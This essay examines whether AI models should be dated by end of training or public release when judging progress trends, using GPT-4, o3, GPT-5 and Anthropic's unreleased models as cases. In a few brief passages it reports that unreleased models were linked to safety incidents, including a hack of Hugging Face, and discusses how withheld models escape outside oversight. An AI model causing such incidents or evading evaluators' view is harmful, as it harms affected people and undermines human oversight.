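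Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI because most of its benchmarks are private. This matters because Anthropic's staff can use the same benchmarks to decide what to improve, which could make scores rise faster than the models' general ability. A lab may also prefer to find no acceleration, since finding one could trigger costly safety measures.

In its defence, Anthropic says that anyone can apply the method to public benchmark scores, and that it shows outside reviewers some of its private evidence. For Mythos 5.1, it shared scores on 212 benchmarks with METR, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also lists nonpublic results from the company's monitoring for signs of accelerated research.

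METR also ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. This is a useful but limited check on Anthropic's figures. METR relied partly on information that Anthropic had chosen to share, and it wrote that its Mythos 5.1 assessment was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had crossed any threshold in its own policies.

The AECI also measures general capability, which may not track how useful a model is for research. Anthropic has a test called CoBench, in which a model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did slightly better on CoBench than Mythos 5.1, although Mythos 5.1 has the higher AECI score.

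The two measures differ more on an unreleased model that Anthropic's August risk report calls Model 2. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the AECI puts Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, or little more than a month of progress, but that the model did far better than Mythos Preview on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it on a broad range of other skills, which would hold down its score on a general index.

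## The case for dating a model by when training finished

People who date models by when training finished argue that a trend in AI progress should track when each capability first existed. The delay between training and release depends on how long the lab tests the model, when it wants to launch a product and what its rivals are doing. This delay varies between models, so release dates reflect both the speed of research and decisions that have little to do with it. An unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2 has no release date, even though its capabilities already exist.

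Suppose a lab's capabilities rise by exactly one point a month, and the time from training to release varies with a standard deviation of two months. Every model falls exactly on the trend line when plotted by training date, but the models scatter around it by about 2 points when plotted by release date. A model that the lab held back looks behind trend, and one that it rushed out looks ahead of it. Using release dates also makes the fitted line about 8% too shallow for models spread evenly over two years, because random errors in dates flatten a trend.

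The lag between finishing training and release can also grow over time. If a lab releases one model a month after finishing training and a later one five months after, and the releases are 24 months apart, it finished training them only 20 months apart. Release dates would make its progress look a sixth slower than it was. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI capabilities will outpace society's ability to understand and react to them. Anyone who follows only release dates would not see that gap widen. A lab could also put off a finding that its model is ahead of trend simply by releasing it later.

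### Why GPT-4 came out seven months later

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, but training had finished in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. The release came between 6.4 and 7.4 months after training finished, depending on the day in August. OpenAI had been working on the model and its deployment plan since early August, which points to the upper half of that range. It also began recruiting outside experts that month to look for flaws in the model.

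OpenAI has given several other figures for the wait. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported spending six months on aligning the model, which means training it to follow users' intentions and stay within the company's rules. The system card originally gave eight months for safety research, risk assessment and iteration. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) put the safety work after training at more than six months, as did the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). Counting back from the release date shows how these figures can all be right:

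| Figure | What it covers | Implied start |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months | Safety research, risk assessment and iteration | mid-July 2022 |
| About seven months | Everything after training finished | August 2022 |
| Six months | Aligning the model | mid-September 2022 |

An eight-month period would have begun before training ended. Labs can test a model that early because they save checkpoints, which are copies from partway through training. The current version of the system card gives six months instead, and a footnote adds that some safety work, including tests of checkpoints, began earlier. The six months of alignment would have started a few weeks after training ended. OpenAI hasn't published a detailed schedule, so some of the difference may be rounding.

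The avoidable share of the seven months is harder to establish. Part of the wait was strategic, as OpenAI says it took that time partly because it worried that GPT-4 would push other labs into a race and lower safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months and having a quieter launch than GPT-3's would each reduce the risk.

But GPT-4 also needed work before most people could use it. The raw model continues text, and users had to prompt it carefully to get answers to questions at all. OpenAI fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, argued with some users and threatened others, so a well-behaved version may not have existed much earlier. If so, OpenAI spent much of the seven months finishing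 GPT-4 rather than holding back a finished product.

### How redating changes the verdict

Suppose we move one model's date back by L months and leave the trend line where it is. On the new date, the line is lower by L times its monthly slope. Dividing by the slope to get months gives exactly L:

new months ahead = old months ahead + L

But the earlier models also waited for release. If each of them waited T months, redating them moves the whole line back by T months, which makes it higher on any given date by T times the slope. The two changes partly cancel out:

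new months ahead = old months ahead + L − T

Only the excess over the typical lag remains. GPT-4's lag was about seven months, so the effect on its verdict depends on T:

| Typical lag of earlier models (T) | Change in GPT-4's months ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 months | +7 |
| 1 month | +6 |
| 3 months | +4 |
| 5 months | +2 |
| 7 months | 0 |

Epoch AI notes in an analysis of how long AI chips stay in use that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. GPT-4's gap was seven months. If we assume a gap of three months for other models, dating them all by when training finished moves GPT-4 four months earlier relative to the rest. The frontier was rising by 8.3 ECI points a year in that period, so four months equals about 2.8 points. Redating GPT-4 alone would credit it with the full seven months, or 4.8 points.

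The lag between the end of training and release doesn't need to be the same for every earlier model. A least-squares line passes through the average date and average score of its models, so if the slope stays the same, the line moves back by the average lag, and T is that average. If lags grew over the period, as in the example of the two models released 24 months apart, the line also becomes steeper, and the same number of points corresponds to fewer months.

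The faster AI improves, the more progress a given lag between the end of training and release hides. In seven months, AI gained 4.8 ECI points at the pace before April 2024 and about 9 points at the pace that followed. Time horizons double about once in seven months at METR's long-run rate, and nearly twice at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

### How long other models waited

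Estimating T requires training dates for other models, which labs rarely publish. The few dates available suggest that long waits were common:

| Model | Training | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about March 2022 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | about 8 months |
| First Claude | summer 2022 | March 2023 | 6 to 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months |
| GPT-4 with vision | 2022 | September 2023 | almost 9 months or more |
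| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | early 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | early 2024 | October 2024 | 6 to 9 months |

Several of these lags are uncertain. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier. Most people first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already sold developers access to closely related models, so the true lag may be much shorter. The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that it was trained nine to twelve months earlier. He didn't specify which of the two versions he meant, so only one of the two lags may apply.

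A model can have more than one release date, as GPT-4 does. OpenAI finished training the version with vision in 2022 and gave some users early access, but did not release it widely until September 2023. An analyst who scores GPT-4 on a benchmark with images could therefore date its release six months later than an analyst who uses only text benchmarks.

If a seven-month lag was typical, dating GPT-4 by when its training finished doesn't change the verdict on whether it jumped ahead of trend. These models may not be representative, though, because a lab that delays a release for safety has a reason to publicise the wait. The time outside testers had a model before its release is also evidence, since the lag must be at least that long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled largely by Claude Opus 4.6 with human spot checks, collects these periods.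 It leaves out the many models whose developers never disclosed a testing period, so it can't provide a reliable average either. Labs sometimes disclose internal dates, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview.

The lag between training and release matters most when it differs between the groups being compared. DeepSeek released V3 two months after the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Amodei put V3's training in November or December 2024, so V3 was at least six months behind by training date. The same problem affects comparisons between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were an average of four months behind the closed frontier. If closed labs hold their models for three months longer than open labs do, the gap in what the labs can build is about seven months.

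### What had finished in August 2022

Labs train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text and uses most of the computing power. Post-training, which includes RLHF, then turns it into something like a chatbot. "Finished training" can refer to the end of either stage. OpenAI's August date must refer to pretraining, because the company kept fine-tuning GPT-4 for months afterwards.

In Jeremy Kahn's (2023) *Fortune* article on GPT-4's launch, Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said this fine-tuning took about six months and that some of the feedback came from people using ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the launched version of GPT-4 can't have finished post-training before December. That version existed by 10 March 2023, when OpenAI's staff tested it for flaws. Counted from the end of post-training, GPT-4's release lag was between four days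 and three and a half months.

Those who prefer the August date reply that the model already had its important capabilities by then. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model, which has had only pretraining, with the RLHF model on multiple-choice exam questions. On average, they did equally well. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that RLHF makes exam results worse unless the company works to prevent it.

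OpenAI could also predict part of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Shortly after the training run began, it fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power:

loss = aCᵇ + c

C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit the small models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here from OpenAI's own code. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Before training ended, OpenAI also used a similar method to predict GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. If a lab can forecast a capability from the size of the training run, it makes sense to credit the capability to that run rather than to the launch months later.

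Other abilities came later. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with RLHF. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested only early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. The version OpenAI launched could handle longer texts and, in some cases, was better at solving problems.

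One way to handle this is to date each score by the model version that produced it. OpenAI ran GPT-4's base model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so August 2022 is a reasonable date for that score. GPT-4's score on the simulated bar exam, in about the top 10% of test-takers, came from an RLHF model, so it needs a later date. METR measured GPT-4's time horizon on versions that OpenAI had already released.

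The end of pretraining has become a worse guide since then, because labs now add more capability in post-training. DeepSeek built R1 by further training the base model behind V3. Dating by pretraining would give both models the same date, despite the large gap between their ECI scores. The end of post-training is a better date for reasoning models, but it is closer to release, so using it instead of the release date makes less difference to the verdict.

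### Which rivals count

Redating a model also changes which models it is compared with. GPT-4's base model scored 86.4% on MMLU. The best public result in August 2022 came from Google's PaLM, introduced that April. By March 2023, Google had also published results for Flan-PaLM, an improved version.

| Date given to GPT-4 | Best public rival | Rival's score | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | PaLM (April 2022) | 69.3% | 17.1 points |
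| March 2023 | Flan-PaLM (October 2022) | 75.2% | 11.2 points |

The rival was four or five months old on either date. The leads differ by almost 6 points because Google's best published score rose by that much between April and October.

Most of that rise came from fine-tuning. Google made Flan-PaLM by training PaLM further on instructions for many tasks, and OpenAI's report groups it with models that may have had benchmark-specific tuning. GPT-4's base model had no such fine-tuning and was given only five worked examples before each question. The best outside model that OpenAI lists for this kind of test is U-PaLM, another version of PaLM from October 2022, which scored 70.7%. GPT-4's lead over U-PaLM in March 2023 was 15.7 points, only 1.4 less than its lead over PaLM. On a like-for-like test, the choice of date matters much less than it appears to in the table.

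The 17-point lead also counts GPT-4 from when it existed inside OpenAI, but its rivals only from when they became public. Other labs had unpublished models too. Anthropic finished training the first Claude that summer, and Google may already have had Flan-PaLM, since fine-tuning PaLM takes far less computing power than training it from scratch. If Google did have it, GPT-4's lead in August 2022 was at most 11 points, no larger than at release.

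OpenAI's own GPT-3.5 belongs in the comparison as well. OpenAI published an MMLU score of 70.0% for it in 2023, but had trained it by early 2022. If GPT-3.5 could already score that well by August, GPT-4's lead over the best existing model was no more than 16.4 points, even without counting Flan-PaLM. An unpublished model with a higher score would reduce the lead further.

Dating every model the same way would require a list of everything the labs had trained by each date, and no such list is public. Analysts can instead subtract an assumed lag from each release date and repeat the calculation for a range of plausible lags. As the assumed typical lag rises from one month to seven, GPT-4's gain relative to the trend falls from six months to zero.

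## The case for dating a model by its public release

People outside a lab can check when a model was released but not when its training finished. Release dates are also available for nearly every model. Epoch AI's database lists a publication date for 3,718 of its 3,731 models. It has no field for the date training ended. The closest field is training duration, which is filled in for only 558 models (15%).

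The release date also applies to the version that outsiders test, so the score and the date describe the same version. Most people gain access at release. Businesses can then start using the model, and rival labs can measure it and study its answers.

Supporters of release dates accept that some models take longer to be released than others, but this makes little difference to the slope of a trend line over a long record. The two-month variation that makes a two-year trend line 8% too shallow makes a six-year one, roughly the length of METR's record, less than 1% too shallow, because the errors stay the same size while the range of dates triples. A long record doesn't help in judging a single model, which may still have come out two months early or late.

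### How METR and Epoch AI choose dates

METR says it dates a model by the day its lab first publicly announced it. Epoch AI uses the date of "publication, announcement, or release", which can be three different days. If it knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. It also dates models that the public never got to use. The data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, its analysis of 149 models, list Google's PaLM under 4 April 2022 and DeepMind's Chinchilla under 29 March 2022, and mark both as unreleased.

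Epoch AI and METR often give different dates for the same result. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, Epoch AI takes its time horizons directly from METR but assigns some dates differently. The METR dates below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's results.

| Model | METR's date | Epoch AI's date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
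| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 18 September 2023 | 552 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 29 February 2024 | 4 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 20 November 2024 | 191 days |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 12 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | none |

Most of the large gaps arise because Epoch AI uses the date of the exact version METR tested, while METR uses the date the model first appeared. Kwa and colleagues tested later stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but kept the original models' dates. Epoch AI gives the GPT-3.5 stand-in its own date, a year and a half later, but like METR, it dates the GPT-3 stand-in to GPT-3's announcement in May 2020.

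The choice of release date can determine whether a model belongs on the frontier. METR measured GPT-4o's time horizon at 9.2 minutes, which was a record in May 2024, just above GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5 minutes. By 20 November, the date Epoch AI uses for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached about 30 minutes, so an analyst using that date would leave GPT-4o off the frontier.

In its index, Epoch AI combines benchmark results only from models with the same name and release day. GPT-4o therefore appears three times, with scores of 128.3 in May, 128.9 in August and 129.8 in November. The total rise of 1.5 points equals about a month of progress at the pace of the time. Giving the November score to the May release would overstate GPT-4o's position relative to the trend by about a month, whereas dating the whole model to November would understate it by more than six months.

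### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version because it worried about misuse. It then released larger versions in stages. From the start, researchers could read about what the full model did, but they could not run it until OpenAI released it in November. METR dates GPT-2 to the February announcement, and Epoch AI dates it to the November release.

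GPT-2 is the earliest point on METR's long-run trend, so its date has an unusually strong effect on the slope. A least-squares line through the 17 record-holders in METR's original results gives a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's figure. Changing only GPT-2's date, to November 2019, shortens the doubling time to 184 days. The steeper line is also higher at the recent end, so Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, goes from about six months ahead of trend to about five.

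METR still uses its original GPT-2 estimate in the long-run fit for its updated task set. Its trends since 2023 and since 2024 exclude GPT-2, so they don't depend on which date is right for that model.

### o3's preview and release

OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), written on the day of the preview, predicted that public access would start in late January with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January but did not release o3 for another two and a half months.

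METR's rule of dating a model by its first public announcement would date o3 to December, but METR and Epoch AI both use April. If every other model kept its date, using December would put o3 nearly four months further ahead of trend.

Comparing o3 with OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, shows the effect of mixing the two kinds of date. OpenAI first showed o1 on 12 September 2024, when it released an early version, o1-preview, and released the full model on 5 December. METR estimated a time horizon of 41 minutes for o1 and 91 minutes for o3, a little more than one doubling.

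| Dates used | Days from o1 to o3 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Full release for both | 132 | 115 days |
| First showing for both | 99 | 86 days |
| Full release for o1, first showing for o3 | 15 | 13 days |

Two models are too few to show a trend, but the last row would be misleading with any number of models because it includes the wait before o1's release but not the wait before o3's.

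A better reason to prefer April is that OpenAI previewed one model and released another. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested both. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the December preview scored 76% on the benchmark's semi-private test, and 88% with 172 times as much computing power. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 41% for the released o3 at its low setting and 53% at medium.

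OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and other products. Unlike the preview, it could handle images, and users couldn't buy as much computing power per answer as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model on it directly. The two models' settings aren't equivalent either. At its high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for ARC Prize to score. So the fall from 88% to 53% doesn't measure how much ability o3 lost between December and April.

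Something similar happened on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI claimed more than 25% in December, and Epoch AI measured about 10% in April. OpenAI had again changed the model, and Epoch AI had also changed the benchmark.

METR measured the 91 minutes on the April version, so April is the right date for that result. An analyst who wants to use December needs scores for the December model, and few exist. People who prefer earlier dates can still point out that OpenAI had a model in December that did better on ARC-AGI than anything it sold in April. A trend line of public releases leaves out that model.

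### Four meanings of "release"

"Release" can refer to the announcement, the start of limited access, general availability or the first independent test. For many models these dates are close together. ARC Prize tested o1-preview within about a day of its launch, as it describes in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). For o3 the dates were far apart, and the first independent test came before the announcement. ARC Prize had already tested a preview when OpenAI announced the model, four months before o3 became generally available.

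The date of the first independent test depends heavily on how busy the testers are. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. It published results for o3 on the day of release, so it must have started earlier. It added Gemini 3 Pro to its results 11 weeks after release and DeepSeek-V3 after six months. Dating models by METR's first result would make DeepSeek-V3 look half a year less advanced for its time than dating them by release.

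A limited release is harder to classify. Only selected users could try Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, but METR published a result for an early version on 8 May. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at the end of May that stronger safeguards would soon let it offer Mythos-level models to all customers. Claude Fable 5 followed in June.

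The public therefore got this level of capability about two months after the first outside users did. April is the better date for judging what those selected users could do to find flaws in their own software, and June is better for judging what an ordinary criminal could do.

### Models that labs never release

Some models will never have a release date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two of them. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

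According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the risk report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. Model 2 therefore probably existed by mid-July, but nobody outside Anthropic can date it more exactly. Its lead on the AECI equals only a little more than a month of progress, so leaving the model out hardly changes a trend based on that index.

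The gap may have been much larger by the autumn. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. In one public sign of such models, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

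### What a trend of public models measures

A trend line of public models measures how fast capability reaches the public. Whether it also shows how fast the labs are improving depends on the lag, the time between a lab first reaching a level of capability internally and the public getting a model at that level. The public model can be different from the internal one. For example, Model 1 may never be released, but the public already has Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable.

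Suppose a lab's best internal model improves by one point a month and the lag is three months. The best public model is then always three points behind. If the lag stays at three months, both lines rise by a point a month. If the lag grows by three months over a year, the public receives only nine months of internal progress in those twelve months. In general:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − months of lag added per month)

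Over two years, the same internal progress of 24 points could look like any of these:

| Lag at the start | Lag at the end | Public gain | Public pace per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 24 points | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 18 points | 0.75 |
| 9 months | 3 months | 30 points | 1.25 |

The public trend understates the labs' progress when the lag grows and overstates it when the lag shrinks. If the lag is constant, the public trend has the right slope but shows any change in it late. For example, if the lag is six months and the internal pace doubles in January from one point a month to two, the public trend keeps its old slope until July. By then the internal model is 12 points ahead of the public one instead of 6, even though the lag hasn't changed.

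Mills's report doesn't establish that the lag has grown, because faster progress alone could make internal models seem far more powerful than public ones. A six-month lead makes a model's time horizon about 1.9 times as long at METR's long-run rate of progress, but 3.2 times as long at the latest rate. Mills gives no scores or training dates that would distinguish faster progress from longer waits before release.

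An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, which would lengthen the lag if training continued at the same pace. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. That kind of delay doesn't lengthen the lag, because it postpones the internal and public models together. But Anthropic also told Mills that it may slow down or hold back.

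If some labs stop releasing their best models altogether, the public frontier will depend more on the labs that still release theirs. Mills also describes a proposal for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products that use them for science, mathematics and other fields. The public would then benefit from models that have no public release date.

### Replies from supporters of release dates

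Supporters can answer that a trend of public models is still the right one for questions about what people can use. METR describes its time horizons as measurements of public models, and readers don't have to treat them as a measure of what labs have built. But unreleased models can also affect people outside the lab. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to them, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal model can also speed up work on the next public one. Anthropic uses Model 2 to write code and generate data, which may be having this effect.

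Outside evaluators offer another answer, because they can sometimes see information that the public can't. METR, for example, tests some nonpublic models. To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator with this access could notice a widening gap long before it appeared in release dates.

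This depends on labs granting access, and they can choose which models to show. METR also waits until a model is public before putting it on its chart, so a model that a lab never releases never appears there. But an evaluator could correct the slope of the public trend without a score for any secret model, by publishing only how many months the lag had grown or shrunk since the year before.

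## How infrequent releases make steady progress look like a staircase

Labs improve their models continuously, but the public gets the improvements in batches. The best available score stays flat until a better model comes out, so a chart of it looks like a staircase even when progress is steady. Each release looks like a jump if it is compared only with the model before it.

### How big a step to expect

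Suppose capability rises at a constant rate r, and the time between releases is D. Each release then beats the last one by:

step = r × D

Every release is also exactly on the trend line, so a bigger step means only that the wait was longer. Just after a release, the best public model is level with the line. The line then keeps rising while the model stays the same, so just before the next release the model is a full step below the line. On average, the best public model trails the line by half a step, or r × D ÷ 2.

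In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier for reasoning models rises by 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, the release schedule alone produces very different steps:

| Release schedule | Step over the previous best | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One release a year | 14 points | 7 points |
| Three equal labs taking turns, one release every four months | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| One release every six weeks | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |

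If three labs take turns and each releases one model a year, a lab's new model beats its own previous one by 14 points but the latest rival model by only 4.7. The lab can advertise the larger number and a sceptic can quote the smaller one, even though the model is exactly on trend.

The shortfall would exist even if labs released every model on the day they finished it, and any delay in releasing them adds to it. Irregular schedules also make it larger, because most days fall within the long gaps, when the shortfall has more time to grow. If gaps between releases alternate between 2 and 10 months, the best public model trails the line by about 5 points on average, compared with 3.5 for a release every six months.

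A change in release schedule can also look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose labs move from yearly releases to one every six weeks over two years, while underlying capability keeps rising by 14 points a year. The best public model's average shortfall from that capability drops from 7 points to 0.8, so the best public model gains about 34 points over the two years while underlying capability gains 28. Progress therefore appears to be 17 points a year instead of 14.

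In its April 2026 report on whether AI has accelerated, Epoch AI guarded against this staircase effect by drawing a straight line between successive record-holders. If the record was 100 in January and 112 a year later, this method gives a value of 106 for July, whereas carrying the old record forward gives 100. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with both methods. Interpolation works only in hindsight because it requires knowing the next record.

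### GPT-5 and its possible predecessors

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, written just after the launch, called it a solid step along the trend line but nothing like a step change. It also said progress had felt slow for a while because labs were releasing models so often that each step was small.

METR's time horizons make it possible to check this against several predecessors. In METR's original figures, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. To compare steps of different lengths, we can convert each into a doubling time:

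months per doubling = months between releases ÷ log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

| Comparison | Months apart | New horizon ÷ old horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33.5 | 36 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 28.8 | 25 | 6.2 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 1.49 | 6.5 |
| Grok 4 to GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 3.0 |

Epoch AI compared the 25-fold and 36-fold gains and found both consistent with the longer trend. The gain over o3 was only 49%, but it took less than four months, so it implies almost the same pace. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users would have seen a 25-fold improvement in a single release, even though GPT-5's score and its place on the trend would have been the same.

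Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 gives a much faster pace, but it covers only 29 days. At METR's long-run rate, the record time horizon would have grown by about 11% in that time, from 110 minutes to 122. GPT-5's 137 minutes was 12% higher than that. If GPT-5's true horizon was 122 minutes, the doubling time since Grok 4 would be 6.4 months instead of 3.0. The same change would lengthen the doubling time since o3 from 6.5 months to 9.1, but the doubling time since GPT-4 only from 6.2 months to 6.4.

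An error of 12% is small for a time-horizon estimate. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes. When METR reran o3 on the same tasks with different testing software, its estimated horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, a larger change than a month of progress would produce.

The ECI shows the same pattern. GPT-5 scored 150.0 when the reasoning line was at 150.1, so it was on trend. Its gain was between 9 and 10 points a year over both GPT-4 and o3, but 39 points a year over Grok 4.

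METR has since revised the horizons. In January 2026 it published new estimates from its larger task set:

| Model | Original horizon | January 2026 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 109 minutes | not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

On the new estimates, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's instead of 25 times, and the doubling time between them falls to 4.9 months. The doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 falls to 4.5 months. But the new tasks also shortened the doubling time of METR's whole trend since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, so GPT-5 still looks roughly on trend. (The original figures here differ slightly from those above because METR has published several versions of them.)

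If METR's March 2026 correction cut GPT-5's horizon by the maximum of 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the ratio between them would be 49 and the doubling time 5.1 months. Mixing old and new estimates can also mislead. Dividing GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes by Grok 4's old estimate of 109 would suggest that the time horizon had doubled in a month, but most of that gain comes from the change of tasks.

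A short gap caused the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra noted that its horizon of about 12 hours came two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, which implies a doubling every two months. METR then recalculated the horizon without the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the set, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5 stays at five hours, the doubling time rises to almost five months. A few machine-learning tasks account for nearly all of the drop. METR found no sign of cheating on them and thought the drop showed how much a small number of tasks can affect one model's result.

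Opus 4.6's large step did turn out to be a sign of faster progress, since Kinniment and colleagues later found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. GPT-5's small step over o3 was a poor guide to later progress. Interconnects expected benchmark progress to slow a little after GPT-5, but seven months later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 8.6 ECI points higher than GPT-5, a pace of about 15 points a year.

### GPT-4's year in the lead

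GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead of any later model, at 98 days. By July 2026, 17 models had held the lead since GPT-4, for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. Epoch AI's September 2026 data also show 17 changes, but only nine were between labs. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another.

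The Decoder also reports that steps since GPT-4 have become more frequent but smaller, as the formula predicts for more frequent releases. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose 11 times, by 1.8 points and once every 49 days on average. But the size of a step had little to do with the wait before it. The longest wait, 104 days, ended with a gain of 2.0 points, and the shortest, 16 days, with a gain of 2.4. Measurement error and real differences between models are about as large as the steps.

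A model can hold the lead for a long time because few others come out or because it started far ahead. GPT-4 is an example of the second. Developers released dozens of models during its year in the lead, including Claude 2, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and none scored higher. The next leader, Claude 3 Opus, beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. If both had been on a line rising by 6 points a year, the gap would have been almost 6 points.

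A model that is m months ahead of trend keeps its record for about m months if every later model is exactly on trend. A flat stretch in the frontier can therefore mean that the field is catching up with an unusually good model, not that progress has stopped.

The length of GPT-4's lead doesn't depend on one lucky result. Its score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and OpenAI's June 2023 update scored about 4 points lower than the original. Even with the update's score, GPT-4 would have led for about ten months, until GPT-4 Turbo passed it in January 2024, by Epoch AI's dating.

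Many later changes of leader are less certain. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a new lead, however small, and says that several leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the data used for the July count, but 0.8 points behind by September.

Launches can also come so close together that most aren't steps. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported new models from xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' own index were only three points apart, and none of the four launches set an ECI record.

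### When steps are real

The staircase formula assumes that capability rises smoothly between releases, but a lab's progress may happen in jumps. A large training run can take months and produces its best model at the end, and a new training method may do little until researchers get it to work. In that case, a lab may release models infrequently because it has nothing much better to release in between.

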